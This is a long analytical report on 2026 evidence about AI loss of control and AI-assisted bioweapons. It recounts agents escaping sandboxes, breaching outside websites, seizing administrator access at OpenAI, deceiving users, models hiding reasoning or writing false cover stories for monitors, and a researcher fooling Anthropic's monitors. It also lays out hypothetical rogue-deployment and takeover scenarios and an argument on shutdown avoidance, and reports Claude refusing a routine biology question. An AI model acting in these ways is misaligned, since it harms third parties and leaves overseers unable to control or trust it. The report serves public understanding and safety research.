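The total includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around restrictions. Some incidents happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. An agent's failed search for a way out of a sealed test environment counts the same as a break-in to a stranger's server.

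A few of the incidents that OpenAI and outside researchers had recently disclosed were clearly more than failed attempts. The 53 uploads of users' images did harm even if nobody lost money, because the users no longer controlled who could see their pictures. Agents also breached an Australian government website without its owner's consent. OpenAI's agents tried to hack US government sites too, but attempts should be counted separately from breaches.

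When judging harm, whether an agent could reach real systems matters more than whether its developers called the exercise a test. A test in a simulator can't hurt an outsider, but AISI's July test was connected to the internet and reached a real maintainer, and Anthropic's tests led to deleted records at a real company.

How alarming the total is depends on the number of runs. Mills reports that companies such as Anthropic carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Suppose there were 20,000 episodes in 500,000 runs:

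20,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.04, or 4%

With 5 million runs, the rate would be 0.4%. With as many runs as there were transcripts in Anthropic's search, it would be about one in 24,000. None of these figures is a measured rate. The reported total combines at least two companies and includes incidents from real use rather than test runs. One run can also produce several incidents, as when Mythos 5 took 17 actions in nine runs.

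A similar rough calculation bounds the financial harm. If each of 20,000 episodes had cost $5,000, the total would be $100 million, just enough to count as "severe". Most of them caused no known harm, so the actual total is probably far lower, unless a few expensive breaches are not yet known. The investigators were mainly concerned about control. OpenAI, which considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident it had seen, paused training of its most capable models that month while it worked on safeguards.

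### Why a 1.5% rate does not carry over

Mills notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was working, in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had designed these tasks so that the only way to solve them was to escape, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model tries to escape during customers' tasks.

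The rate in ordinary use has two parts:

Attempts per task = (share of tasks with no permitted solution × attempt rate on those tasks) + (share of other tasks × attempt rate on those tasks)

The test measured only the attempt rate on tasks with no permitted solution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents perform 10 million tasks a day and that one in 1,000 has no permitted solution. At an attempt rate of 1.5%, those 10,000 tasks would produce 150 attempts a day. If the model tried to escape on one in 10,000 of the other tasks, they would add about 1,000 attempts. Most attempts could therefore come from tasks of a kind the test did not cover.

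Impossible tasks also arise in ordinary use. AISI created some by accident, and customers do the same when they forget to share a file or grant a permission. But customers' agents normally run with protections that the testers had removed. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. With these protections, fewer escapes would succeed, but the model might still make as many attempts.

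Severity ratings from tests have a similar limitation. In AISI's replay, another Claude model, Opus 5, ran the simulated challenges and also classified what the agents did. Any maintainer it recorded an agent attacking did not exist. A grading model could label every run "catastrophic" even if no one had suffered any loss. The label is the grader's guess about the damage that might follow if the target were real and the attack worked.

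Estimating an actual loss would also require knowing how often attempts against real targets succeed and how much damage is never recovered, but there are only a handful of live incidents. In the two best-documented attempts by Mythos 5 to spread malicious code, a maintainer rejected the code in one, and 15 systems installed it in the other.

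## Could an AI company lose control of its own agents?

Most of the agents in those incidents were being tested. AI companies also use agents for everyday work, including much of the programming that goes into new models. Agents doing that work are supposed to use the company's computers, so staff might be slow to notice if one started using them for something else.

In a limited sense, a company has already lost control of its agents. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the July attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that the agents did things that would be serious felonies if a person did them. But OpenAI halted the test soon after its staff began investigating. It is harder to know whether agents could keep running after a company tried to stop them. METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the attack, published the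 best evidence on this in May 2026.

### What four companies showed METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, along with unpublished information such as how their staff used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, summarises the results. The access was valuable because companies use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders normally see only the released version.

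METR wanted to know whether agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It considered what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden deployment would need most.

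METR also tested a company's defences from the inside. One of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and METR says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so they had no equivalent of private notes. METR therefore thought they would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

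### Forty-four incidents

METR based its view of the agents' behaviour partly on real cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 came from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list a better guide to how agents ordinarily behave.

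In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it seems, because METR could list only incidents that somebody had noticed. If an agent had erased the evidence, the incident would probably be missing from the list. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept quiet.

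The list also cannot show which company has the worst agents, because the public cases mostly reflect which companies publish them. Of those 24 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's technical reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count of 44 also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those it considered most interesting.

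METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Most of the evidence about motive therefore concerns agents trying to complete tasks. A rogue deployment could begin that way if secretly using more computers helped an agent with its task.

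### Starting and lasting

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Hidden agents would find it much harder to stay hidden than to get started. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's checks have a 10% chance each month of finding them. The agents would have about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of staying hidden for a year and an 8% chance for two years. But if they could weaken the checks until the monthly chance of detection fell to 2%, their chance of staying hidden for two years would rise to 62%.

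METR's more comforting finding also depends on a company deciding to investigate, and a company able to shut down a rogue deployment may still take weeks to realise that it has one. In June a monitor at OpenAI raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, saw similar weaknesses in two exercises it ran in 2025, in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at an AI laboratory. Its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes from them that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI can do.

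### What July changed

The International AI Safety Report had reached a less alarming conclusion in February. It found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a severe loss of control. Such a loss would require capable AI systems that were inclined to undermine control and had enough access to do it.

The writers identified two large gaps in capability. The first was in working alone for long periods. Agents lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to surprises, though they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's figure of days or weeks, published three months later, is much higher, but it covers only work that is easy to check, and METR does not say that agents complete it reliably. The writers reported that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months. Growth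 at that rate would add only about a third in three months, so most of the difference comes from what the two groups measured.

The second gap was persistence, an AI system's ability to keep running when people try to shut it down. Models had shown this only in certain laboratory experiments. In at least one, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) to new servers. Outside such settings, models could not reliably complete steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. The test results shown for these steps came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old by February 2026.

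The July attack made much of the first finding and part of the second out of date. Agents kept joint projects going for days by handing work to one another, and they adapted when a route was blocked. They also regained administrator control at OpenAI after the company had replaced a compromised system. But no public evidence shows that they copied their own weights elsewhere, and nobody has seen agents hold out against people who knew about them and were determined to stop them. The broader conclusion that AI could not yet cause a severe loss of control has therefore held so far.

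*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda dated August, repeats that current capabilities are insufficient. It cites the February report for this, so it provides little new evidence about what happened in July.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI has said little about what the agents did with their administrator access between 13 and 19 July, which the outside investigation did not cover. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment at OpenAI. He doubted that they had, because he thought the consequences would be obvious by now. That may be too optimistic, since a small deployment could go unnoticed by doing very little.

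### From a foothold to a takeover

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a few hidden agents could lead to a takeover that starts inside an AI company. In this scenario, each step makes the next easier, and people supply most of what the agents need because they keep building better models and giving them more work.

| Link | Closest evidence | How far the evidence goes |
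|---|---|---|
| Agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company | In July agents gained administrator access at OpenAI. In May METR judged that agents could start a small deployment but not defend it | Access observed; ability to start judged partly from tests; lasting not shown |
| The agents bring in later, stronger models and weaken the monitoring | In July agents running on a second model used material that earlier agents had left | A handover observed; control over a later model's goals not observed |
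| The agents control the company and its development of new models | Companies already give agents significant engineering work | Delegation observed; loss of the company argued only |
| Governments and armies depend on these agents, which then seize power | None | Argument only |

For the second link, the hidden agents would have to make later models loyal to the group. This requires much more than handing over files, and nobody has reported agents doing it in a company's real training. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes an earlier version of this worry, in which agents that help build AI sabotage safety work and create an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers. This scenario was also hypothetical.

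There is weak evidence that agents might interfere with monitoring. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* relays a claim by an anonymous Reuters source that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. Reuters could not link this to the July attack. If the claim is true, this would be more serious than any of METR's 44 incidents.

The third link depends on whether people can still check agents' work. A company whose agents write most of its code can stay in control if its staff understand the code and can reject it. As the work gets harder to check, staff may use other agents to review it, and Cotra's argument becomes stronger if those reviewers have also joined the hidden group.

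The fourth link is the weakest. Cotra writes that governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems" by then, but doesn't explain which systems would let agents seize power, or how long militaries would take to become that dependent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect advanced AI to spread slowly through society. If they are right, that dependence could take years to develop even if AI companies themselves changed quickly, and the hidden agents would have to avoid discovery throughout. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this expectation, and also the pair's view that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals. METR's results partly support each side on the second point, because routine monitoring could have caught all the known incidents, but one person could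 defeat the monitors with modest effort.

### A forecast that falls due in February 2027

Cotra added a forecast to her essay on 30 August 2026, writing that leading agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months," or by 28 February 2027. She meant a secret and lasting deployment inside an AI company, well beyond the minimal one that METR had found plausible in May.

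Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by then. Her first version, as quoted in *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, encouraged this reading because it put the remark about being more than halfway to a takeover directly before a prediction of extremely rapid progress over six months. The revised version gives a date only for the first step in the sequence.

Cotra's forecast could be correct without any rogue deployment happening, because it concerns what agents will be able to do. If a secret deployment did happen, the public might not hear about it. The best check would be to repeat METR's assessment with the models that companies have in February. If those agents still could not hide from an active investigation or survive a serious effort to shut them down, the forecast would have been wrong. She said "likely" without giving a probability, so a miss would count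 against her view but would not refute it.

### Would agents seek that much power?

Many sceptics think the argument fails at a much earlier step. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the classic case for catastrophe needs three things nobody had observed: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with its own strategic awareness, and deadly misalignment that engineers cannot fix. He writes that people designed every major advance from 2023 to 2025, at rising cost. Spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over part of that period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He concludes that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already visible, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

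El Louadi's figures for MMLU do not show that progress was slowing, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach it. His point about self-improvement is better, but Cotra's scenario does not need an AI that redesigns itself without help, because people go on training stronger models and the hidden agents take advantage of them. El Louadi also wrote that measured rates of catastrophic failure were falling by orders of magnitude each year. That does not fit the rise in simulated attacks that AISI found across three OpenAI models in 2026.

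The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more durable objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, but points out that this does not mean the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a takeover, we would need a reason to think that agents will care so little about people that they would be willing to end human control to gain power.

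Some researchers have tried to explain mathematically why an agent would avoid being shut down. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, an agent does better under most possible goals by keeping its options open, and being shut down closes them all. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can reach six outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different value. Shutdown has the highest value in only one-sixth of the possible ways to assign those values to the outcomes. In the other five-sixths, the agent does better by staying on.

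Thorstad replies that training does not choose an agent's values at random. A person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her does not have that preference by luck, even though there are far more ways to harm her than to help. He also imagines engineers replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland. Either this gives engineers an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would see Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown, and we can learn little about its behaviour by counting its options.

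This is a good reply to the theorem, but Thorstad's evidence about the values of real models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But in AISI's replay, Claude Mythos 5 often answered that its attack would harm a real person and then carried on. A model's good answers to moral questions are poor evidence of how it will act during a long task.

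The July agents also took administrator control without any general drive for power, because it helped them fool a test. Thorstad could fairly answer that breaking rules to pass a test is still very far from disempowering humanity, and METR did not find agents grabbing long-term power, which supports him. His paper removes one reason to think that building capable agents would normally lead to takeover, but it doesn't show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

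### Artificial tests and poor engineering

The quality of the evidence is also in doubt. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight traits that could contribute to a loss of control. Three team members rated each study on whether it measured the right trait, covered all of it and applied outside the experiment. No study earned a high mark for applying outside the experiment.

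The six authors rated the evidence for six of the traits, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible". The two studies of AI copying itself had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, or knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, because good test scores might reflect memorised facts. Three of the authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger.

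These grades describe how good the evidence is, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. The studies cover models only up to the middle of 2025. Since then, models have become much better at recognising tests, which is one part of situational awareness. GPT-6 Astra did this in most of AISI's simulated runs. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous traits realistically, because a fully realistic test of a takeover would itself be dangerous.

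The July attack was realistic, since it reached another company's live systems, but people disagree about what it showed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have prevented it entirely. She thinks OpenAI benefits when people credit its models with autonomy, because that excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. A Lawfare essay argues that alarm about the attack also served as a product demonstration, though it does not accuse OpenAI of arranging the attack for publicity.

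Khlaaf may be right about prevention. If so, stronger isolation could stop Cotra's chain of events at the first step. But OpenAI had two months of warnings and still left the weaknesses in place. Agents can exploit careless engineering without human-like intentions, and companies in a hurry will probably be careless again.

### What laboratory staff said in November

*AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a newsletter from September 2026, summarizes a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that models were quickly becoming harder to monitor. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased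 models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

In the spring, METR thought monitoring would probably work because the best models had to write out their reasoning. But Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for their monitors. If this is common, one of METR's main reasons for reassurance no longer holds for the newest models.

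The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no rates and describes no individual tests, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens or how much harm the models could have done. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

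Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from accessing them as customers, but it would not prevent the first step in Cotra's chain of events, which takes place inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

It would also make outsiders more dependent on the access companies chose to grant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need after a serious incident, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, access to training data and the ability to run the models themselves. The investigators of the July attack had only some of this.

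## Biological weapons: what trials with people show

A takeover by AI agents would be unprecedented, but people have tried to use disease as a weapon for centuries. The worry is that AI could help future attackers succeed.

Biological attacks are the form of misuse people cite most often when discussing mass deaths, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, several times the expert survey's "catastrophic" threshold of one million deaths. Modern deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people. The anthrax letters mailed in the US in 2001, for example, killed five.

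An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Carlini's argument about phishing works because agents cost almost nothing to copy, which isn't true of laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that distinguishes attackers by their resources. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter.

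AI could greatly help people who want to make biological weapons but lack the skill. Researchers try to measure this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Language models did very well on written tests by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then tested whether such models would help beginners do real laboratory work.

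The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

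In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether participants could complete three core tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had registered this as their main measure in advance. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both success rates were well below what the researchers had assumed and what forecasters had predicted on average.

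| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This is only suggestive, because the more tasks researchers test, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

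### What a null result rules out

The risk ratio is 0.79 (5.2% divided by 6.6%), where 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6, from the control group's 6.6% to about 17%.

The result makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have helped. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the researchers had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing them.

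Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure. That description is fair, but the trend is not an established effect.

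The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could take longer and do both, and might already have some training.

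### Why written tests gave a different answer

A second trial, published the same month, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners hard biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

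Both trials used models from around mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference in their results. The tasks probably explain most of it. An expert who writes a test question uses the right terms and includes the facts needed for an answer. A beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it and judge whether the advice makes sense. Even with good advice, the beginner still has to do the work by hand, which may be why both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

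Scoring also matters, because a written test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas a laboratory project fails if any necessary step fails. In an invented example, a beginner with a 50% chance of success at each of five steps has about a 3% chance of finishing the project. If AI raised the chance at every step to 70%, the chance of finishing would be about 17%, more than five times as high. But if one step still had only a 5% chance of success with AI help, the beginner's chance of finishing could not exceed 5%, however much AI helped with the other four.

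People also get less from the models than they could. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI working alone often beat the beginners who were using it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

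Other hands-on evidence is limited. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also tested people with no laboratory experience, but Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

### A trial that aged quickly

A reanalysis published in November 2026 casts doubt on whether the Active Site result proves, as many people concluded, that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. Part of that task was planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis tracked one planning choice and counted 56 people in the AI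 group as getting it right. Of those, 12 finished the task, which suggested a hands-on success rate of 21%.

The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%. Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer badly written questions better.

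If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who got as far as choosing materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan in 2025 were likely to be the more able ones. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

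Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and call relying on people's lack of laboratory experience a weak security strategy, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, since five beginners completed the core tasks without AI. But those five had a stocked laboratory, and even with one, more than nine in ten of the others failed.

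Such trials go out of date quickly because AI develops so fast. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors points out that four new frontier models came out while it was running. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old. He proposes running a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but later trials could reuse much of that work.

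The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the risk would rise by a smaller factor than the uplift, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

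### Trials with trained biologists

Trials with beginners may miss the first serious danger if it comes from trained scientists, who can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The physician Céline Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that Anthropic blocked them although no law required it to. The cases do not show how much Claude helped.

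Companies have run small trials with experts and published the results in system cards, their technical reports on new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which five teams of three worked on plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but when Anthropic examined the plans closely, it found critical gaps in all of them. The reported uplift is weak evidence because it rests on the participants' own impressions. The gaps are somewhat reassuring, although a group with months to work could have closed some of them.

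Another exercise in the same card gave the strongest sign of expert-level help. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an AI specialist to design ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. The work took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is possible, but all six teams used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large that advantage would have been without it.

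The plans people write with AI help are improving quickly. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, about a third fewer than the 6.6 made by those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A protocol with four critical errors would still fail.

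These trials have the same main limitation as written tests, which is that nobody carried out the plans. Researchers could instead test experts on harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. In an essay, METR calls for such trials and warns that they will be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

### Safeguards before proof

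Without waiting for such trials, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that check questions and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections.

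Anthropic's policy required the stricter level both for a model that had crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and for one that the company could not show to be safely below it. Anthropic had anticipated this situation with its previous model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections early because it wanted practice with them before later models made them necessary. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

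The reasoning resembles buying insurance. A safeguard is worth having if

chance of an attack × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the safeguard

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that costs $100 billion, and that filters would halve that chance. The filters would save an expected $50 million a year. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* argues that in biology a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for near-certainty can also do harm. Companies also need months to build good filters, and METR's essay recommends that they have them working before a trial shows an urgent need.

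But the same formula could justify almost any restriction if people can choose whatever probability they like. The probability has to be based on evidence, and the safeguards do have drawbacks. SecureBio regularly tests models on 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering only about 37% of the harmless questions before a jump to 57% in early November. Some of those questions are deliberately close to the line between harmless and hazardous.

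*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a researcher's routine question about processing clinical samples, while several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered it well. This was one question with one grader, but it shows a basic limit of filters on company servers, which don't affect models run elsewhere. Companies also can't tighten protections on a model that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models.

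Anthropic acknowledges in its June system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

### When precaution is read as evidence

If a company adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, others may cite the safeguards as a sign that the danger is real. For example, Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's early trials "demonstrated notable uplift on bioweapons acquisition" and contributed to the stricter safety level. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous.

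The trials behind that sentence were small and tested only written plans. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it compared. Anthropic deserves credit for running one, and the result was a reasonable ground for caution. But a better written plan is still far from a working weapon, as the Active Site trial later suggested.

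Anthropic had stated the uncertainty plainly, so most of the blame for this confusion lies with people who repeated the decision without the caveat. Even so, its wording was unclear to at least one reader, who, in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, could not see how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Both models get the same protections, but only the first would have been found to need them.

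A more serious version of the objection concerns what happens afterwards. According to the June 2026 card, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold once enough safeguards are in place. It found that whether Mythos 5 had crossed it was "difficult to say with full confidence", and again applied the protections. That is sensible for a company deciding how to release a product, but it leaves the public with a series of precautionary decisions, each for a stronger model, and no measurement of how much the danger has grown.

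Others suspect a commercial motive. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) whether people in AI give dire warnings to raise the value of companies about to sell shares. She answers that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle. The biology filters are some evidence against a commercial motive, since they turn away paying scientists.

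### What agents add

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people asking AI for advice. An agent can also do some of the work itself, at least the part done on a computer. Biologists increasingly use specialised AI tools to predict or design molecules, but these can be hard to operate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents could run such tools for beginners and let experts test far more designs than before. In the Active Site trial, a planning error stopped many participants, who could have avoided it while working at a computer. An agent might now avoid this sort of error even if the user didn't ask the right question.

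Agents might also weaken attempts to keep dangerous tools private. Some developers withhold part of a tool's design, and AISI is testing whether agents can rebuild the tool from what is public. If they can, withholding details would protect much less, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

Agents are still poor at deciding what to do next in real research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records a laboratory had at 20 real decision points, without revealing what it did next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Supplying that hint takes expertise, which is another reason to expect agents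 to help experts first.

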